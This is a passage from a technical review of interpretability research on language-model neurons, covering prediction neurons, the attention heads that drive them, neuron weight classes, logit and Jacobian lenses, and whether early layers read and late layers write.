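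The cut-off in step 3 is relative, so some heads will nearly always pass it. GPT-2 Large has 20 heads per layer, so 640 heads can feed a neuron in layer 31. If their scores followed a normal distribution, about 15 would count as active on any prompt, however little they contributed. The score also measures only direct contributions, so it omits the effect of a head that excites an earlier neuron, which then excites the next-token neuron.

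### Two heads for "number"

Neuron 364 in layer 31 promotes "number". One attention head activates it in rankings, such as "peaked at number one". Another activates it in phrases for identification numbers, such as "passport number" and "account number". Because the neuron promotes the same word in several unrelated contexts, its output is easier to describe than its triggers.

A neuron for " as" shows a similar split. One of its heads is active on prompts like "will be available as early as" and inactive on prompts that end in "such as" or "so long as". According to GPT-4's explanation, the active prompts express an approximate time, a range or a comparison. A simpler rule would be that they already contain an "as" followed by an adjective.

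Neo and colleagues found similar heads in smaller GPT-2 models and in Pythia. In GPT-2 Small, for example, one head activates a "then" neuron after an "if" condition in shell scripts.

### How well do the explanations work?

To score an explanation, Neo and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers on the ten new prompts with the head's real activity:

E = ½ × [TP/(TP + FP) + TN/(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "active" and "inactive" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. The paper describes the score as the average of the true positive and true negative rates, but the printed formula divides by the number of answers of each kind that GPT-4 gave. Suppose a head is active on four of the ten prompts, and GPT-4 labels one of those four active and the other nine prompts inactive. The printed formula gives 0.83, while the average of the two rates is 0.63. Random guessing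 gives about 0.5 on either version.

The mean score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, only slightly better than guessing. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 20 random neurons from each of the same five layers, the mean was 0.558. Random neurons therefore showed about three quarters of the same improvement over guessing.

The difference between the two sets of scores is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²). Using 30 prompts instead of 20 to write the explanations lowered the mean to 0.565, a change more than half as large as the gap between next-token and random neurons. Mean scores in the other models ranged from 0.574 in Pythia 1.4B to 0.650 in GPT-2 Small. Random neurons were scored only in GPT-2 Large, so we can't tell how much the other models' scores depend on the type of neuron.

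The scoring rule may also raise the baseline. If GPT-4 gives the same answer to all ten prompts, one half of the formula is undefined and the score is just the other half. For a head that is inactive on seven of the ten prompts, GPT-4 would score 0.7 by answering "inactive" every time.

With only ten test prompts, some explanations will also look good by luck. Random guessing gets at least eight out of ten right about 5.5% of the time, so about 27 of 500 heads would reach that level by chance. The "number" heads are more convincing than their scores alone would make them, because a reader can see the difference between the two sets of phrases. But the mean score is low, so such clear cases are not typical.

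Some low scores reflect GPT-4's limits. Neo and colleagues found heads that were active only when a phrase from earlier in the prompt was being repeated, similar to the contexts that drive induction heads. In one example, "How many minutes are there" occurred twice. GPT-4 missed the repetition and suggested that the active prompts had a more complex context. The repeated phrases differed from prompt to prompt, so the prompts had no shared wording.

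#### Removing the heads

As a further check, Neo and colleagues set each head's output to zero and measured how much the probability of the neuron's token fell. It fell more on prompts labelled active than on those labelled inactive, in all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested. The fall was small relative to the original probabilities, perhaps because other heads respond to the same contexts or take over when one is missing.

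This shows that the heads help predict the token, but not that they do so through the neuron. A head can also raise the token's logit directly or act through other neurons. A stricter test would remove the head while holding the neuron at its normal activation. If the probability then hardly fell, that would suggest the head's effect passes mostly through the neuron.

### Other ways to find the trigger

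Tracing a neuron's activation back to individual words is harder than tracing it to heads. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found that most of the attribution for neurons in later layers went to the start-of-text marker. They suspect the cause is attention sinks, the tendency of heads to attend to the first token when they have little information to move. They excluded the marker from their descriptions of neurons' inputs because it would otherwise have looked like the main trigger of nearly every late neuron.

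Researchers can also look for a neuron's triggers without collecting its top examples. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) estimates how much each token in the surrounding text contributes to a first-layer neuron through heads whose attention falls off slowly with distance. The method fixes the current token as "the", so any differences must come from the context. The selected neurons tended to respond to recognisable properties of the surrounding text. The method covers only the first layer, where the heads' inputs come directly from token embeddings. In late layers, the residual stream also contains the outputs of all earlier layers.

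Avrahamy and colleagues looked for separate triggers in a neuron's gate weights, using the vocabulary channels that ROTATE finds. They took the 1,000 texts that most strongly activated each neuron and assigned each text to the channel that best matched the residual stream. They then removed one channel v, scaled to length 1, from the gate weights w:

w_ablated = w − (w · v) v

The neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts assigned to that channel and stayed close to normal on the others. The way the texts were assigned made some fall likely, but the small effect on the other texts shows that the triggers are largely separable.

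They also tested whether the channels' descriptions explained real activations. A language model was given a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the matching description from five. It was right 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The neurons were chosen at random, so the result doesn't show whether next-token neurons have more triggers than others.

### Comparing what a neuron reads and writes

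A next-token neuron may fire because the model is predicting its token. If the residual stream already points towards "review", a late neuron could detect that direction and add more of it. Its input and output weights would then be similar, which researchers can check without running the model.

Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in their 12 gated models this way, comparing its output weights with both its input weights and its gate weights. They treated two sets of weights as unrelated if their cosine similarity was between −0.5 and 0.5. They ignored the sign of the cosine between the output and gate weights, because negating both the input and output weights flips that sign without changing the neuron's behaviour.

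This gives six classes. The table also shows how many neurons in OLMo-7B belong to each class, and how many of those are prediction neurons according to their output weights.

| Class | Output and input weights | Output and gate weights | Neurons | Prediction neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Similar or opposite | 260 | 21 |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | 122,347 | 62 |
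| Depletion | Opposite | Similar or opposite | 847 | 187 |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | 12,483 | 87 |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Similar or opposite | 23,942 | 136 |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | 192,377 | 826 |

An enrichment neuron strengthens the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron weakens it. In the conditional classes, a second direction controls whether this happens. For example, a neuron might strengthen "review" only when the stream also contains a signal that a verb comes next. A proportional change neuron detects a direction with its gate, then adds or subtracts that direction depending on a second one. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction different from both of those it reads.

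A neuron that detects a forming prediction and strengthens it belongs to one of the enrichment classes, which contain only 83 of OLMo-7B's 1,319 prediction neurons (about 6%). Another 63% are orthogonal output neurons, so most prediction neurons in this model do not simply amplify the token they promote.

The label "orthogonal" is loose, however. In OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors rarely exceeds 0.05 in absolute value, so a neuron with a cosine of 0.4 is labeled orthogonal even though its weights are strongly related. Gerstner and Schütze found that many orthogonal output neurons have cosines just outside the range for another class, rather than close to zero.

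#### Examples from OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze examined one prediction or suppression neuron from each class, using its weights and its strongest activations on 20 million tokens of text:

- The enrichment neuron promotes "review" when the stream already points that way. It fired most strongly on the line break after the description of an e-book, just before the heading "Reviews".
- The conditional enrichment neuron promotes "well". It fired most strongly on "Oh", where the text continued with ", well".
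- The conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" when the stream points towards words like "today" and "nowadays" and away from "these". This makes sense if the text could continue with "these days".
- The orthogonal output neuron promotes "there" when the stream points towards words like "here" and "therein". It fired most strongly after "here or".

The "there" neuron responds to a related word, which shows how a neuron can help form a prediction without first detecting that prediction. The "again" neuron is the example of depletion, but Gerstner and Schütze found that it can also strengthen "again", so a neuron's class alone isn't enough to tell what it does to a prediction that is still forming.

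Several of these neurons use their gate and input weights to check for the same thing in two ways, which makes the trigger more specific. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, in two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with (1, 0) as its gate weights and (0, 1) as its input weights has a strong positive activation only when both coordinates are positive. If both weight vectors were (1, 0), the second coordinate would make no difference.

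These examples are among the clearest in the model. For most classes, the researchers picked the neuron with the highest kurtosis, and they acknowledge that the interpretations may not apply to less interpretable neurons.

#### How the mix changes with depth

In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of all neurons write in a direction similar or opposite to one they read. The share reaches about 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early and middle layers of all 12 models. Fewer neurons in the late layers write along a direction they read, and those that do are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

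The details vary by model. In Yi-6B, 68% of first-layer neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, which almost disappear after that and then return in the middle layers. In OLMo-1B, 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16 are conditional depletion neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons in early layers add related information about a concept the model has just read, but they had not tested this by ablation. For example, one such neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Ireland", and the tokens that match its input weights include "Irish" and "Dublin". These early neurons probably don't serve to strengthen a next-token prediction, which would explain why so few of OLMo-7B's conditional enrichment neurons are prediction neurons.

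### When the gate is closed

The classes are named for what a neuron does when its gate is open, meaning that the dot product with the gate weights is positive. Suppose an enrichment-type neuron has an input dot product of 2. If the gate's dot product is 3, Swish gives about 2.86, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output weights. If the gate's dot product is −1, Swish gives about −0.27, and the neuron subtracts 0.54 times its output weights, which slightly weakens what it detected.

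In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token in the ten pretrained gated models they studied. In the middle layers, 53% to 91% of neurons had output weights that pointed at least slightly along their input weights. Each of these neurons subtracts only a little when its gate is closed, but together they make the MLP reduce most of the directions it reads.

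To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. At the start, the next MLP cancelled about 34% of the previous layer's contribution. By the end, this effect had vanished, while it stayed at 32% in a copy trained with the normal gate function. The modified model also predicted text less well.

These measurements cover layers from roughly one-eighth to five-eighths of the way through each model, before the layers where prediction neurons are most common. They still show why a neuron's weights alone cannot establish that it strengthens a prediction. A researcher also has to check the signs of the two dot products on text where the model is forming that prediction.

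### Neurons that detect a word and write against it

For some neurons, the current token is enough to describe what makes them fire, and their output weights promote plausible next tokens. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found such neurons in the first half of the layers in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons have no gate, and their activation is exactly zero unless the input is positive, so it is clear when a neuron fires.

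To find these token detectors, they recorded activations on over 5 million tokens and applied three conditions:

1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings.
2. Of these, keep only the tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
3. The remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of the firings.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Different layers mostly cover different words, so together the detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens.

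Voita and colleagues then looked at the detectors' logit effects. The "weather" neuron, in layer 5, raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers that of "weather". A "school" neuron in layer 10 raises "girl", "boy" and "district" and lowers "school". The "weather" neuron fires on "weather" whatever the context, so it activates like an input detector, though someone who looked only at the token it raises most might call it a prediction neuron for "patterns".

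More than 80% of the token detectors write in a direction that lowers the scores of the tokens that trigger them, compared with about half if the direction were random. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes information about the current token as it builds a representation of the next one. Researchers had previously assumed that this information only became harder to find as later layers added to the residual stream.

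The evidence comes from activations and weights, not interventions. As with early neurons in GPT-2, the logit effect is ambiguous. Writing against "weather" might remove information about the current token, make the model less likely to repeat "weather" immediately, or both. To separate the two effects, a researcher could ablate the detectors, then measure how well a probe identifies the current token in later layers and how often the model repeats that token.

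## Do early layers read and late layers write?

Every layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so in a literal sense all layers do both. The idea that early layers read and late layers write is more specific. It holds that early layers work out what the text says and that late layers turn the result into scores for the next token. The argument for it starts from the counts by depth and has four premises:

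1. Neurons and features tied to the current token are most common in early layers, and those that act directly on the next token are most common in late ones.
2. This pattern comes from what the layers do, and not from measuring tools that work badly in some layers.
3. A neuron that does one of these jobs does little of the other.
4. Everything a layer contributes to the output goes into the next token.

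The counts from GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, OLMo and Gemma support the first premise well. How much the others matter depends on the conclusion, which comes in three strengths:

- A trend: output neurons tend to become more common with depth.
- Separate stages: the layers form groups that do different jobs, with fairly sharp changes between the groups.
- Separate populations: some neurons read, and other neurons write.

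The share of output neurons can rise with depth without the model having distinct reading and writing stages. If the share rose by one percentage point per layer, from 1% in the first layer to 30% in the thirtieth, there would be no boundary between stages. Even a model that changed sharply halfway through might not have separate populations of reading and writing neurons, because many neurons could do both jobs.

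### Four proposed stages

Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed an early version of the idea in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). A tokenizer may split a word like "refurbishments" into several tokens, none of which carries the word's meaning. In their account, early neurons assemble tokens into words and phrases (detokenization), and late neurons turn concepts back into tokens (retokenization).

Lad and colleagues expanded this into four stages:

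| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning | Probes detect word meaning best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into predictions of tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens becomes more certain |
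| Residual sharpening | Remove what is no longer needed | Suppression neurons appear, and MLP outputs grow |

In Pythia 2.8B, Lad and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 that links the last token of a long word to its first token. The head did not do this when the last few tokens of the text did not form a word. A head like this could give a later neuron the information it needs to recognise the whole word.

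The evidence for feature engineering is weaker. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of five models, but at only a little above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The rise and fall may be real, but the probes evidently missed most of the models' information about word meaning.

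Residual sharpening was tested by running a block of five neighbouring layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of a model made its final predictions more certain, and repeating one at about 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark results. But sharpening is only part of what late layers do, because entropy neurons can make predictions less certain. These neurons act on the output, so they fit the view that late layers write, but only if writing includes adjusting confidence as well as choosing tokens.

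Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages may take place in one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. They called the four stages a framework in the preprint's abstract, but a hypothesis in the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

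### Deleting and swapping layers

If layers do different jobs, deleting or reordering them should do different kinds of damage. Lad and colleagues tested this on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They either swapped two neighbouring layers or deleted one layer, so that the residual stream skipped it. They then compared the model's predictions with its normal ones.

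The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy on the top-ranked token without retraining. This range must leave out the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions. The damaged models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though it left GPT-2's predictions mostly intact. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

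Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, also deleted single layers. They too found that the first layer was sensitive to deletion, but deleting any later layer hardly raised perplexity. So the evidence that the last layer is special is less consistent than the evidence that the first layer is.

Residual connections help explain why models tolerate these changes. Ferrando and colleagues express a simplified model with two attention layers as a sum of four paths from the embedding to the logits. One path skips both layers, one goes through the first layer alone, one through the second alone, and one through both. Deleting the second layer removes two of these paths, but the other two work as before.

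The experiments are better evidence for a special first layer than for four stages. If two middle layers can be swapped without much harm, they probably do similar or independent work. We would expect that within a stage, but also if there were no stages and every layer slightly improved a shared prediction. A boundary halfway through the model would be easier to believe if swapping the layers on either side of it did unusual harm, but Lad and colleagues report such harm only near the two ends.

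They also compared the outputs of every pair of layers, and the result better supports the idea that layers work in stages. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and other models, the layers formed blocks, with high similarity between the outputs inside each block. The outputs of neighbouring layers are always somewhat similar because the residual stream carries most of its content forward, but the blocks suggest that this similarity drops faster at some depths than at others.

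### What the logit lens misses in the middle

Much of the evidence about depth relies on the logit lens, which assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at every layer. If that assumption fails in the middle layers of Gemma 2, the failure could explain why SAE features there had low input and output scores.

Arad and colleagues defend the lens by pointing out that many features already have a coherent list of top tokens in layers 0 and 1. This is a good defence for early layers but may not apply to middle ones. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so near the input the lens can be used to recover the current token directly.

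The logit lens can miss a concept that the model already represents. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the unembedding vector for "basketball" is (0, 1). At layer 10, the model stores the concept as (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1). The logit lens at layer 10 computes the dot product of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is 0, so it does not detect "basketball".

Two other lenses try to correct for such changes. The tuned lens, from the paper by Belrose and colleagues, learns a separate linear map for each layer, trained so that the result matches the model's final output. The Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic and is the subject of Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It computes

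J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how the final vector changes when the vector at layer ℓ changes slightly. The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. In the small example, J_10 would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "basketball" would appear. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the formula would reduce to the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last several layers and differ in earlier ones.

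#### Hidden steps

The difference between the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens matters when a question has an unstated middle step. One of the Anthropic team's prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to get from webs to spider, then from spider to 8. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, which favors showing "8" as soon as it is predictable, and the Anthropic team found that this lens does tend to skip ahead to the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

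They then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the residual stream alone, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step, such swaps produced the new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer itself. If the "spider" direction had worked only by containing a bit of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

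Longer calculations spread across more layers. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 is the last, 21 ranked first in the lens at about layer 71, and 42 did about eight layers later. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. So features that score low on both the input and the output can still have a specific function, and at least some of the apparent gap in the middle layers is due to the limits of the logit lens.

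#### Sensory, workspace and motor layers

The Anthropic team divides the model into a "sensory" region up to about layer 38 on the same scale, a "workspace" up to about layer 92, and a "motor" region at the end. In one example, they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence containing "crookedly". At the token "ook", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then switched to the next token, "edly", in the final few. In general, the lens's top tokens almost never matched the predicted token in the early layers, matched it slightly more often in the middle, and matched it much more often in the last few layers.

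This is the clearest evidence for stages, but most of it depends on the lens, which might fail in the first third of the model. To check the first boundary another way, the researchers blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit". They varied the proportions and measured which country the residual stream resembled more. In early layers, the resemblance changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38 onwards, the stream stayed close to one country as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to the other, so the boundary also appears without the lens, at least for country names.

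Even so, the Anthropic team warns that the change is more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is. Some predictions also bypass this region. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace as the model processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information that kept the output in Spanish must have taken a route that the swap did not affect.

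The boundaries also differ from those of Lad and colleagues, who put the start of prediction about halfway through the model, whereas the motor region covers only the last 8%. Prediction neurons in GPT-2 XL peaked at about 85% of its depth, which these boundaries would place inside the workspace. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and methods are very different, but the depth at which writing starts clearly depends on how writing is defined.

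*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, considers the existence of stored intermediate steps well supported and the lens a rough way to find them. The lens can only show concepts that have a token of their own. For example, many models split numbers into digits, so a direction for twenty-two would have no matching token. According to the review, the lens is also likely to produce false positives. The Anthropic team found that the part of the residual stream the lens can describe with a few tokens never accounted for more than 10% of the stream's variation, so most of what the middle layers contain remains undescribed.

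### A circuit made of neurons

The Jacobian lens shows what the residual stream contains but not which neurons put it there. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the model answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the top five logits' total, measured by activation times gradient. They then manually picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The model's layers are numbered 0 to 31.

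| Group | Layers of its neurons |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 0, 5 |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 30, 31, 31 |

The table shows a trend from reading to writing. The neurons for "Dallas" are near the start of the model, and those that promote the answer are at the very end. Neurons for Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, are in between.

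But the stages in the table overlap. Neurons for the words "state" and "capital", which are both in the question, appear as late as layers 20 and 21, while the first "say a capital" neuron is in layer 17. So neurons related to the question and neurons related to the form of the answer coexist for at least five layers.

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the way expected from its label. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. The groups therefore have the roles in the table, but they may not be typical. The researchers picked the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the six groups match categories that Anthropic researchers had already found in a different model in 2025. It is unknown where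 the other 234 neurons would fit.

Both kinds of description can apply to the same neuron, as they do for neuron 8079 in layer 23, one of the "say a capital" neurons. According to its automatic description, which is based on its activations, it fires on "is" in text about state capitals. It also affects the model's answer. When the researchers varied its activation between zero and twice the normal value on 50 questions about state capitals, they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of them.

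### Are there separate reading and writing neurons?

Neuron 8079 is easy to classify because its effect is clearer than its trigger. The claim that neurons fall into two populations requires most of them to be similarly one-sided, with either the trigger or the effect much clearer than the other. The best evidence for this claim is that few of the Gemma 2 features Arad and colleagues tested had both high input and high output scores.

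Those few appear in more than one part of the model. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has forms of "have" as its top tokens, an input score of 0.91 and an output score of 0.13. Steering with it made the model write "been". A feature in layer 13, halfway through the model, responds to forms of "enter" (input score 0.78, output score 0.39), and steering with it made the model write "into" repeatedly. Both features respond to a word and promote what often comes after it, and the one in layer 3 does so with 22 of the model's 26 layers still to come.

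Such features are probably more common than they look from the scores, because the input score misses triggers that the feature does not itself promote. The "weather" neuron in OPT, for example, would look like a pure output unit. Many features could therefore have both a clear trigger and a clear effect without both scores being high.

Many units also belong to neither population, such as entropy neurons, the features in the middle of Gemma 2 that score low on both sides, and neurons like those for Texas, which connect one step of a calculation to the next. So a model does not seem to contain two sets of neurons that we could separate with a better test.

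### Computation for later tokens

So far, writing has meant changing the prediction of the next token. But attention heads at later positions can also use what a layer adds to the residual stream. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model looks up facts about the person, including basketball, before the text mentions a sport. This hardly helps to predict the next token, "plays", but a later position retrieves the fact when it becomes relevant.

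The Jacobian lens counts effects on later tokens as well as on the next one. According to the review, versions limited to a single token did only slightly better in the Anthropic team's tests than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement over the logit lens came from including later tokens.

#### How far ahead one vector reaches

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, measured how much a single residual stream vector contains about later tokens in GPT-J-6B, a model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". They took the vector at "in", inserted it into an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model would still produce "York" after "New". They trained the unrelated prompt to draw out as much information as possible. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and at the best layer the method recovered the second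 token of the model's continuation 48.4% of the time.

Two features of the test raise this figure. The researchers used only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. They also supplied the tokens in between, so the model had already received "New" when it had to produce "York". This probably explains why accuracy hardly fell with distance. It was 43.7% one token further ahead and 46.9% two tokens further ahead.

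A linear map given only the vector, without the tokens in between, was right 29.2%, 19.0% and 15.8% of the time at the same three distances. A linear map can miss information stored nonlinearly, so the vector could contain more than these figures show. The middle layers therefore contain information about later tokens that a score against the next token would not detect.

#### Why training produces such features

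It may seem odd that a model trained to predict the next token learns features that do not help with it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts:

- Direct learning comes from the error on the next token.
- Pre-caching comes from errors on later tokens, which reach the feature through attention.
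- Circuit sharing comes from computations that do not involve the feature at this position at all. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a feature that is useful in one place also appears in others.

Researchers tested pre-caching on a small artificial task. The first part of each sequence is random, and the second part consists of whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first part. To solve the task, a two-layer model has to mark which tokens come after an "A". These marks don't help it predict the first part, where the next token is random. When the researchers blocked the training signal from later positions, the model could not learn the task.

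In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, circuit sharing seems to matter more. Rofin and colleagues looked at how the model represents squares that make no difference to the next legal move. They estimated how much each part of the training signal had contributed, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
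|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-caching | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

For squares that do not affect the next move, direct learning had no clear effect, pre-caching had a small effect, and circuit sharing probably had a larger one. So a feature in a language model that does nothing for the next token does not necessarily prepare for a later one. It may be there only because the same weights produce it in places where it is useful. Rofin and colleagues also applied their method to a pretrained language model, where the features with extremely high or low influence on future tokens tended to concern code and other formal reasoning.

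#### Planning a rhyme

Interventions can show whether a model uses information about a later token. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude plans its rhymes, and tested this again in 2026 with the Jacobian lens. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight."

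When researchers replaced the planned rhyme "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters because that word comes before the rhyme. The model had stored a word for the end of the line and used it to choose an earlier one. The planned rhyme works like an input to the choice of "morning", although it is also an output that the model has not yet produced.

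This is a problem for a simple division into reading and then writing, because each position passes through all the layers, and the middle layers at one position can prepare for several later predictions. The last few layers fit the division best, since few layers remain to use what they add, and the lens shows mainly the next token there. In earlier layers, a neuron's low next-token score can be misleading. A neuron that helped to store "fight" at the start of the line would do little for the next token, "Prepared", but could affect both "coming" and "fight" several tokens later.
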